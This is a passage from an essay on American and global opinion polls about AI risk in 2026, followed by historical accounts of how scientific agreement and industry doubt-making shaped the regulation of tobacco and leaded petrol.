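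Quinnipiac University asked more directly about catastrophe: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (quoted in full in Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reports that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 per cent. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 per cent opposed it.

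Few people in these polls wanted a permanent halt. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47 per cent chose slowing down, and 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

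The 73 per cent is not comparable with the experts' probabilities. The question was about what "could potentially" happen, so even someone who thought extinction very unlikely could answer "somewhat concerned". When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents.

### How much the wording matters

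Max Roser, founder of the research site Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from 2026. All five used probability samples, meaning the pollsters picked people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up.

In June the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. In March Quinnipiac had asked 1,397 adults by telephone whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55 per cent said more harm while 34 per cent said more good. The positive share was almost four times Pew's, but the negative share was only three points higher. Roser points out that many people take a middle answer when they can. Those with mixed feelings may lean towards "more good" when they have to choose, although being concerned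 about AI is not quite the same as expecting it to do harm.

The negative share can also fall below half. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42 per cent of answers were negative, 17 per cent positive and 32 per cent evenly balanced. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five of Roser's surveys, so opinion seems reliably negative on balance, but how negative depends a good deal on the question.

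Polls by advocacy groups warrant more caution. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for rules on advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June through opt-in online panels. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 78 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards and 8 per cent preferred no regulation. But few people would pick the option for no regulation as it was worded, because it put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, while the option for standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control.

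In the same survey, support for a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's depended on the alternative. Sixty-three per cent chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21 per cent chose it over mandatory standards.

How a pollster recruits people can also affect the results. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, concern rose with age, from 41 per cent of voters under 35 to 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg found the reverse, with negative views among 53 per cent of adults under 30 and 32 per cent of those 65 and over, and AP-NORC also found the young more concerned. The questions differed, but Annenberg and AP-NORC used random samples, so their results deserve more trust here. Roser shows how opt-in panels can mislead with a poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to a random sample, 3 per cent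 did.

### Across parties and over time

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025. A year later the figures were 49 and 56 per cent. This small gap opened because Democrats had become more worried.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans looks wider in polls from the autumn. At the end of May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By September, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said the same in an AP-NORC poll, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Republicans may have followed Trump, who was arguing against a slowdown by then. But YouGov uses an opt-in panel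 and AP-NORC a random sample, so the sampling methods may explain some of the widening.

Republicans are also much less likely than Democrats to consider the risks of AI "very serious". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans chose that description in a poll of 18–21 September. Some of the other Republicans may still have thought the risks serious.

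The parties can hardly be on opposite sides over safety standards. Only 9 per cent of adults in the Quinnipiac poll opposed independent standards, and even if all of them were Republicans, they would be a minority of the party.

The public agrees less about who should set the rules. A Fox News poll from December 2025 found voters split between the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26 per cent) and Congress (24 per cent), with 11 per cent for the president. Trust in the federal government also seems to depend on who runs it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a reversal in which Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI by early 2026, a year into Trump's second term. A safety agency might therefore lose one party's confidence after each election, and partisan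 loyalty could yet divide opinion on the danger itself, as it did with climate change.

General concern about AI has been steady for three years. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in November 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It rose to 52 per cent by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. The share who think AI is advancing too quickly has also been steady, though over a shorter period. It was 63 per cent in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), within a point of AP-NORC's result in September.

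AI improved enormously during those three years, but concern hardly changed. People may have reached a settled view, or the question may measure a general unease that has little to do with what the newest systems can do. In the second case, the answers would be a poor guide to how people would react to a serious accident.

### Outside the United States

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, so polls of Americans are a poor guide to global opinion. In a Pew survey of 37 countries, reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. In an earlier Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea.

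Optimism and anxiety about AI often go together. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos. In it, 59 per cent of respondents thought the benefits of AI products outweighed the drawbacks, and 52 per cent said the products made them nervous. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited. Ipsos (2026) repeated the survey in 32 countries and concluded that attitudes had not shifted much since 2023.

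The British firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported the results in June. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Many said AI that "takes control" was a major source of anxiety. Views of AI's effect on society were most negative in the United States and Canada and most positive in Nigeria, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazil is therefore among the most worried countries in Pew's survey but among the most hopeful in this one. Brazilians may have changed their minds, or they may feel uneasy about AI in daily life but still expect it to benefit their society.

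Trust in regulators varies even more. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. The average was 54 per cent, and the highest share was 81 per cent, in Singapore. Americans who want strict rules may doubt that anyone will enforce them, which is less of a problem in Singapore.

### Where the public and the experts differ

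The public and the experts disagree most about the benefits. The AI Index compares two surveys that Pew ran in 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts, whom Pew found among the authors and presenters at AI conferences. They gave these shares for whether AI would have a positive effect over the next 20 years:

| Area | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
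| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

Few experts or members of the public expect AI to do any good for elections or news. The two groups also have similar fears about misuse, which was the top concern in both the University College London survey of researchers and the Quinnipiac poll.

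People who work on AI may rate its benefits higher because they understand it better, or because they chose the field out of enthusiasm and earn their living from it. They are also less likely than truck drivers or cashiers to expect to lose out from it. In the 2024 surveys, 64 per cent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of experts. By June 2026, the public figure had risen to 71 per cent.

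The public and AI experts both lean towards more restraint. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites a 2024 Pew result that 58 per cent of the public thought the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI, while 21 per cent thought it had gone too far. Another survey in the AI Index, from 2025, found a weaker preference, with 41 per cent fearing that federal regulation would not go far enough, 27 per cent fearing that it would go too far, and more than a third unsure. The survey of AI researchers that Sandle reported also suggests a preference for more restraint.

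The public worries about AI even though it tends to expect slower progress than experts do. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups the same questions about AI's capabilities, the public's forecasts matched the experts' in only 9 per cent of cases. Where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71 per cent of the time. Much of the public's concern must therefore come from something other than expecting imminent superintelligence, such as the loss of jobs or distrust of AI companies. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies.

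### Costs and competition with China

Support for a measure often falls once people hear its drawbacks. Quinnipiac's question included one, slower AI development, and 86 per cent still said yes. But most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so many of them would see a slowdown as a benefit.

Competition with China is a better test of public support for caution, which has held up in polls so far. In a Fox News poll, voters had to choose between developing AI carefully to manage the risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose the careful approach. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China, far below the share for human control, although people rated each aim separately and did not have to choose between them. The Pew Research Center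 found that 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent considered it not too important or not important at all.

None of these questions mentioned higher prices, lost jobs or a delayed cure. A survey by Ipsos and Google came closer to presenting such a trade-off, though Google has an obvious interest in the answer. It asked people in 21 countries which mattered more, and 58 per cent chose advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI, while 41 per cent chose protecting affected industries through regulation. Protecting industries is different from preventing a catastrophe, so the result does not show that people would reject safety rules. It does suggest that opponents of regulation would persuade more people by talking about medicine than about China.

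### AI in the November 2026 elections

Voters can hold an opinion for years without letting it affect their vote. Political scientists call the weight people give an issue its salience, and the November 2026 midterms gave some evidence of AI's salience. Knox (2026), in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, reports that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned with economic issues.

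AI mattered in the 2026 election campaign, mainly through data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which more than half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most important one. Large majorities, including most Republicans, opposed having a data centre built in their community.

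Opinion on data centres turned quickly. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), 65 per cent of voters supported building them nationwide in March 2025 and 14 per cent opposed it. By April 2026, about 36 per cent supported it and 53 per cent opposed it. Over roughly the same period, Pew's measure of general concern about AI moved by two points. Change Research notes that support fell as large construction projects became visible in communities across the country and local governments held hearings about them.

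It is harder to show that the issue changed votes. CBS News concluded that the opposition helped Democratic candidates, because most opponents of data centres voted for them. But Democrats were already more hostile to data centres. In a July poll reported by the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, 53 per cent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed one within three miles of their home, compared with 33 per cent of Trump voters. Many opponents who voted Democratic in November would probably have done so anyway, and most Republicans who disliked data centres still voted Republican.

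Voters who cared about AI safety also had no obvious party to choose. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better than the other at handling AI, even though 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it.

Opposition to data centres may overlap with fear of catastrophe. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between no local data centre and one with no AI-specific rules, 57 per cent chose no data centre. That fell to 38 per cent when the data centre came with safety requirements, protection against extreme risks and retraining for workers. Because the survey bundled these conditions together, it cannot show which of them people cared about. A local council can meet the objection more simply by refusing permission to build, but the company can then train the same model elsewhere.

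## Tobacco: scientific agreement against an industry that denied the harm

Experts agreed that cigarettes were harmful before the public did, whereas the public is uneasy about AI while experts disagree. By the late 1950s, most researchers who had studied the question believed that smoking caused lung cancer, but more than four in ten American adults smoked. The evidence was unusually strong, yet no federal agency gained lasting authority over how companies made cigarettes until 2009.

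### How researchers came to agree

In England and Wales, recorded deaths from lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained part of the rise, and researchers suspected car exhaust, road tar and tobacco of causing the rest. They could not run an experiment that made teenagers smoke for decades, so they used case-control studies, which compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who do not.

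Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung cancer patients from London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who did not have cancer. Nearly all the men had smoked at some time, so the simplest comparison depended on the few who had not. These were 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer and 27 of the 649 without it. The ratio of smokers to non-smokers was therefore about 324 to 1 among the men with lung cancer and 23 to 1 among the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk.

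The amount smoked mattered too. Among the men who smoked, 26.0 per cent of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of those without it.

The interviewers usually knew who had lung cancer, so they might have pressed those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill tested this using 209 patients whom the interviewers had believed to have lung cancer because of mistaken diagnoses. The smoking recorded for these patients resembled that of other patients without the disease.

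Ernest Wynder, an American medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham published a similar study the same year. Thun writes in *When truth is unwelcome* that modern methods would have given the study a relative risk of nearly 7.

On Miller's account of consensus, an outsider should ask whether a shared bias could explain such agreement. Here the likely biases would have made researchers less willing to blame smoking for lung cancer. Most doctors smoked, as did Doll and Hill, who had expected road tar and exhaust to be the cause. Graham, a heavy smoker, had at first seen no need for Wynder's study. He gave up cigarettes in 1951 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

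Critics replied that studies of people's pasts could be biased, so researchers began to record healthy people's habits and follow them over time. In 1951 Doll and Hill asked Britain's doctors about their smoking, and about 40,000 replied. *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, by the US Surgeon General (Burney, 1959), reported the early results for men, and *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reported those for the full fifty years. The table shows yearly deaths from lung cancer per 100,000 men.

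| Cigarette smoking | First 4½ years | Fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 17 |
| Light | 47 | 131 |
| Moderate | 86 | 234 |
| Heavy (about 25 or more a day) | 166 | 415 |

Over both periods, heavy smokers died of lung cancer at more than 20 times the rate of non-smokers. In the United States, Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn followed 187,783 men for the American Cancer Society and found that those who smoked only cigarettes died of lung cancer at ten times the rate of those who had never smoked. By 1957, Britain's Medical Research Council and a study group from four American health bodies had both concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer.

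### Fisher's hidden cause

The most formidable critic was R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he objected that researchers had only repeated the same kind of observation, and that repetition could not fix a flaw every study shared, since none had assigned people to smoke at random. An inherited trait might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to cancer, in which case smokers would get more lung cancer even if cigarettes were harmless.

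Fisher also cited an anomaly that Doll and Hill had reported but could not explain. If smoke causes cancer, inhaling it should increase the risk, but 62 per cent of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67 per cent of the other smokers. Fisher was a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, which was a good reason to check his argument but did not make it wrong.

In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered by working out how strong the hidden cause would have to be. Suppose that a gene affects lung cancer and smoking does not. Let *p*₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and *p*₀ the share of non-smokers who do. Carriers get lung cancer at rate *a*, and everyone else at a lower rate *b*. Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is then

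*R* = [*p*₁*a* + (1 − *p*₁)*b*] / [*p*₀*a* + (1 − *p*₀)*b*].

This ratio is largest when only carriers get cancer. Then *b* is zero, *a* cancels out, and *R* equals *p*₁/*p*₀. Any cancer among non-carriers adds cases to both groups and pulls the ratio towards 1. So *R* cannot exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, and if smokers have nine times the risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among them as among non-smokers.

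If 10 per cent of non-smokers carried the gene, at least 90 per cent of smokers would have to carry it. If 12 per cent of non-smokers carried it, the figure for smokers would have to be at least 108 per cent, which is impossible. These calculations favour Fisher's theory by assuming that nobody without the gene gets lung cancer. If the gene instead multiplied the risk by 20 and 5 per cent of non-smokers carried it, about 87 per cent of smokers would have to carry it, 17 times the share among non-smokers.

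The gene would also have to raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold, which is the second half of the rule as given in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014). Some of the American data showed a risk about sixty times as high in heavy smokers as in non-smokers, and to explain that, both numbers would have to reach sixty.

This evidence does not rule out such a gene. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, concedes that Cornfield and colleagues could not refute every counter-argument. They argued that the evidence as a whole was much more probable if smoking caused cancer than on any rival theory. For instance, lung cancer had become common within a few decades, and *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* credits this trend with defeating Fisher's hypothesis, since a population's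 genes do not change that fast. Among the British doctors, those who gave up cigarettes had a little over a quarter of the lung cancer death rate of those who continued, which also counts against the hypothesis because quitting does not change a person's genes.

Fisher was right that such a gene exists. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) describes a variant on chromosome 15 that affects smoking and separately affects lung cancer risk. At a given level of smoking, the odds of lung cancer are 1.7 times as high for people with two copies as for people with none, far less than nine times.

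A big difference between two groups can be misleading. Zhang and Small recall that the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling compared terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with similar patients who did not. Those who took it survived about 210 days on average and the others about 50, but randomised trials later found no benefit. The patients on vitamin C had apparently entered the study at an earlier stage of their illness.

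Hammond made a more careful comparison, pairing 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers who matched them in age, education, drinking, past illnesses and much else. According to *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026), in 122 of the pairs exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those it was the smoker.

In January 1964 a committee appointed by Surgeon General Luther Terry concluded that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men. Across seven long-term studies, it found nearly eleven times as many lung cancer deaths among cigarette smokers as among non-smokers. The tobacco companies had little ground to call the committee biased against them, because Terry had let them strike names from the list of candidates. He had also excluded anyone who had already taken a public position, and about half of the ten members smoked.

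### How the companies manufactured doubt

By then the cigarette companies had disputed the evidence for ten years. In December 1953, soon after Wynder and Graham reported that painting tar from cigarette smoke on mice gave many of them tumours, the heads of the largest American firms met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. They hired John W. Hill, who ran a leading public relations company. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill advised them to support science rather than shun it. The historian Allan Brandt, in *The Cigarette Century* (2007), regards this as the campaign's crucial idea. Calling for more research put the companies on the same side as scientists, whereas a flat denial would have set them against each other.

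On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies placed an advertisement headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research.

The cigarette makers then set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist who had once run the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. His deputy came from the sugar industry's research foundation, which, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, could have taught the cigarette makers a lot about influencing science. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, Little (1960) wrote that the committee had granted about $3.5 million over six years,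 all to independent scientists.

The plan did not require falsified results. Another historian, Robert Proctor, argues in *Golden Holocaust* (2011) that much of the research was competent, and that the companies valued it as a distraction. Scientists studied real problems in heredity, viruses and the basic biology of cancer, and while this work continued, the companies could say that the question was still open. The committee also publicised sceptics' views, so a journalist who wanted both sides of the story could always find someone to quote.

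Little demanded proof that no study could provide. Burney reported that Little doubted the evidence was enough to establish "a simple cause-and-effect explanation" of lung cancer. No simple explanation was possible because lung cancer has several causes, but this did not make cigarettes less harmful. The law put the burden of proof on those who alleged harm, and companies could keep selling cigarettes during the dispute.

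Fisher raised the same issue more honestly. He thought it rational for a smoker to quit as insurance against a danger nobody could yet measure. But he objected to governments paying for publicity that would frighten "perhaps a hundred million smokers" before scientists were certain.

Tobacco companies expressed more doubt in their advertisements than their own people did in internal documents. Early in 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the published studies and reported that they tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that the firm was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". The sentence "Doubt is our product" appears in a 1969 document from the same company.

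The public learned of most of these papers only after leaks and lawsuits in the 1990s. In 1999 the federal government sued the main companies under a law written to fight organised crime, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them in *United States v. Philip Morris*. She found that they had known for at least fifty years that smoking caused disease, according to SourceWatch's *The U.S. Government's racketeering case against Big Tobacco*. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she also found they had adjusted the nicotine in cigarettes to keep people addicted while denying that they could.

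The penalties were slight because an earlier appeal ruling had limited what Kessler could order. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the result a largely moral victory. Kessler did order the companies to publish corrective advertisements, but they fought the order for so long that the advertisements did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

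### From agreement to law

Congress acted slowly and left the companies some freedom of action. The table lists the main American measures alongside the share of adults who smoked, according to the government's National Health Interview Survey.

| Year | Measure | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Congress requires a warning on packets | 42% |
| 1970 | Congress bans cigarette advertising on television and radio | 37% |
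| 1998 | Companies settle with 46 states | 24% |
| 2009 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gains authority over tobacco | 21% |
| 2022 | Picture warnings still held up in court | 12% |

The 1965 law required cigarette packets to say only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and it stopped states from requiring anything stronger on the packet. The warning later helped the companies in court, where they could argue that smokers had known the risk.

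The advertising ban also did some harm to public health. Since 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had been required to give free airtime to messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7 per cent between 1967 and 1970. Once the ban took the advertisements off the air, this requirement no longer applied, and consumption rose slightly over the next three years.

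Individual smokers sued for forty years and almost always lost, because juries accepted that the smokers had chosen to smoke. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an industry memo warning that the companies could not defend smoking as "free choice" if the smoker was addicted. In the 1990s state governments got around this defence by suing for the cost of treating sick smokers, because the companies could not argue that the states had chosen to take the risk.

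Liggett, one of the smallest companies, broke with the others in 1997 and helped the investigators. The others settled in 1998, agreeing to pay the states $206 billion over 25 years. The settlement restricted marketing, and *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that it also dissolved three industry research bodies, including the successor to Little's committee. The companies covered much of the cost by charging smokers more.

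Other countries wrote many of these measures into a World Health Organization treaty in 2003, along with taxes and smoke-free public places. The United States signed the treaty the next year but never ratified it.

### Why Philip Morris supported a law its rivals opposed

The FDA tried to regulate cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given it the power. A bill to grant that power failed in 2004, and a later version passed in 2009. Philip Morris, which sold about half of the country's cigarettes, supported it. Its rivals Reynolds American and Lorillard opposed it, and opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after the Philip Morris brand.

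They had a point, because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from the leading brand, and requiring approval for new products protects the old ones. Philip Morris had also been preparing for years. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute* describes a 1999 internal presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled questions, while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court.

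Some public health researchers saw the law as regulatory capture. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009) objected that the law stopped states from setting their own product standards and gave companies grounds for years of lawsuits, because the FDA had to consider whether a rule was technically achievable and whether it might create a black market. The concern about lawsuits proved partly right. In 2012 a court struck down the first set of picture warnings required under the law, and *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that companies won another delay to the second set in December 2022.

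Yet the law also banned most flavoured cigarettes and misleading words such as "light", and it let the FDA order companies to cut nicotine, though not to zero. Several leading health groups had campaigned for it. A dominant firm's support showed that the firm expected to do well under the law, but the public could also benefit. This matters when judging AI companies that ask for regulation. Some critics accuse them of reversing the tobacco strategy by advertising danger instead of denying it.

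### What brought smoking down

Scientific agreement had some effect by itself. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 3.5 per cent in the year of the 1964 report, but more than half of that fall had reversed by 1966. Public belief changed more slowly, but the change lasted. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer rose from about four in ten in 1954 to about seven in ten by the end of the 1960s, even though the companies campaigned against the idea throughout.

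Court disclosure came too late to explain most of the decline in smoking. By the 1998 US settlement, the share of adults who smoked had already fallen by more than two-fifths from its 1965 level. In Britain, which had no comparable lawsuits, the share of men who smoked fell from 80 per cent in 1950 to under 30 per cent by 2005, according to Kinlen (2005), in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*. Disclosure did change the companies' standing with governments. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* dates the shift to 1995, when researchers published the first studies of the leaked papers and health officials began to treat the industry as an opponent rather than a partner.

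Price has the clearest measured effect on smoking. In rich countries, a 10 per cent rise in the price of cigarettes cuts consumption by about 4 per cent, so taxes and the price increases after the settlement reduced smoking. The effect of social change is harder to separate from other causes. From the 1970s, non-smokers demanded clean air in offices, restaurants and aircraft, and local rules against smoking followed that demand and strengthened it. Smoking fell by 13 percentage points between 1970 and 1998, although Congress passed no other restriction as large as the broadcasting ban.

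All of these measures relied on the scientific agreement. Without it, a legislature would have had trouble justifying a health tax, and the states could not have recovered the cost of treating lung cancer from the companies. But agreement about the hazard did not settle which measures to adopt, and the companies fought each one separately long after they had lost the scientific argument.

Smokers could also protect themselves by quitting, and millions did so before the law required anything of the companies. Refusing to use AI, however, would not protect someone from a catastrophe caused by other people's systems.

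## Leaded petrol: an industry that supplied the experts

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. Even people who never drove breathed lead from exhaust, so they could not end their exposure as smokers could by quitting. For about forty years, the best-known specialists agreed that leaded petrol did the public no harm. Its makers had less need than the tobacco companies to manufacture doubt, because they employed or funded most of the people who studied its effects on health.

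### Why General Motors chose lead

An engine gets more power from the same fuel if the piston squeezes the mixture of fuel and air harder before the spark lights it. If it squeezes too hard, some of the fuel ignites by itself at the wrong moment and the engine knocks. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a small dose of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to the fuel prevented knocking. GM was far behind Ford in sales and hoped to catch up by selling more powerful cars.

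Ethanol also prevents knock, and GM had patented other remedies itself. Kovarik writes in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* that executives still claimed, falsely, that there was no alternative to lead. Drivers could manage without it, since the American Oil Company sold a lead-free premium petrol in the eastern and southern states for decades, according to *The Automobile and American Life* (2016). But lead was cheap, a few grams treated a gallon, and the companies could control it through patents, whereas any distiller could make ethanol. GM held the patent on using the compound in fuel, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held one on making it. In 1924 the two firms set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell it under a brand name that did not mention lead. DuPont, which owned about a third of GM, was the largest manufacturer of the compound.

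Doctors already knew that lead was a poison that builds up in the body. *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz's history of the early dispute, describes a warning from the chemist William Mansfield Clark that reached the US Public Health Service in October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale. Clark expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. One official proposed experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested using the industry's data instead. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that there were no experimental data, but he was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

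### The deaths of 1924 and the conference of 1925

GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test the exhaust on animals. Bureau officials agreed to keep the work out of the newspapers and avoided the word "lead" even in letters to one another. The first contract, in September 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions, but by August 1924 Ethyl had won the right to approve any paper before the bureau published it.

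That October, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil plant in Bayway, New Jersey, died within days of each other, and 35 more had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe lead poisoning. Men had also died at plants run by DuPont and GM, and counts of the deaths at all three plants range from about 13 to 19. DuPont's workers called their plant "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects.

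New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau of Mines announced that its tests had found no danger to the public. Midgley blamed careless workers. He washed his hands in the compound in front of reporters, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning.

Few outside scientists trusted a report that GM had paid for. On 20 May 1925, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming convened industry, labour and public health experts in Washington. Ethyl suspended sales that month. Frank Howard, who spoke for the company, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that fears alone did not justify giving it up. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice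 Hamilton of Harvard, one of the top experts on lead, pointed out that a company might control conditions inside a factory but nobody could control them across a country.

Most of the public health experts at the conference disagreed with Henderson and Hamilton. They thought it unfair to ban the additive without definite proof of harm, and the president of the American Public Health Association said that city health statistics showed none. Some were less certain in private. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote in confidence that he was convinced there was "some hazard". Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official with a reputation for independence, was secretly a consultant to Ethyl and wrote an unsigned editorial for the association's journal that vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded petrol.

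The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of independent scientists, paid from public funds. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio. Of these, 134 drove or serviced cars that used leaded petrol, 57 did the same work with unleaded petrol, and 61 worked in factories with heavy exposure to lead dust. After seven months, the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided proper regulations controlled distribution and use. Sales resumed in 1926.

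This study looked for the effects of a slow poison in adults who had used the fuel for about two years, and it included no children. Miller's question about who funded the research would not have exposed this weakness, because no company paid for the study. The committee warned that longer use might cause chronic disease of "a less obvious character", and urged Congress to pay for further research. Congress never did, and Ethyl paid for the later studies instead.

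### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a young Cincinnati doctor, conducted those studies. GM had hired him in 1924 to investigate hazards at the plants. At the conference, he promised that if anyone showed that leaded petrol was dangerous to the public, distribution would stop "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should give up something so useful on the basis of opinion.

Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, explains why the companies gave up so little by making this offer, later called the Kehoe rule. They would continue to sell leaded petrol if it was harmless, and even if it was harmful, they would sell it for the decades it would take to prove that. Critics had to prove the harm while the public bore the risk. The promise was not legally binding, and Cumming had told the conference that no federal law let his agency act even if it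 found the additive harmful.

Henderson wanted the opposite burden of proof, with no general use of such a substance until someone had proved it harmless. Defenders of lead reasonably answered, as late as 1975, that nobody can prove a substance has no ill effects. A strict version of Henderson's rule would therefore forbid almost everything new. A milder version would require independent tests able to detect the harm critics feared, and the 1926 committee had asked for tests of that kind.

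The companies left that research to Kehoe. They built and equipped the laboratory he directed at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. He was also Ethyl's medical director. Kehoe described the laboratory as the only source of new information on safe levels of lead for workers and the public. By the early 1970s American refiners were adding more than 270,000 tons of lead a year to petrol.

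### Why the control groups misled

Kehoe argued that lead was a normal part of the human body, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that nobody was poisoned below a certain threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for young children. His evidence that lead was normal came from people he believed were unexposed.

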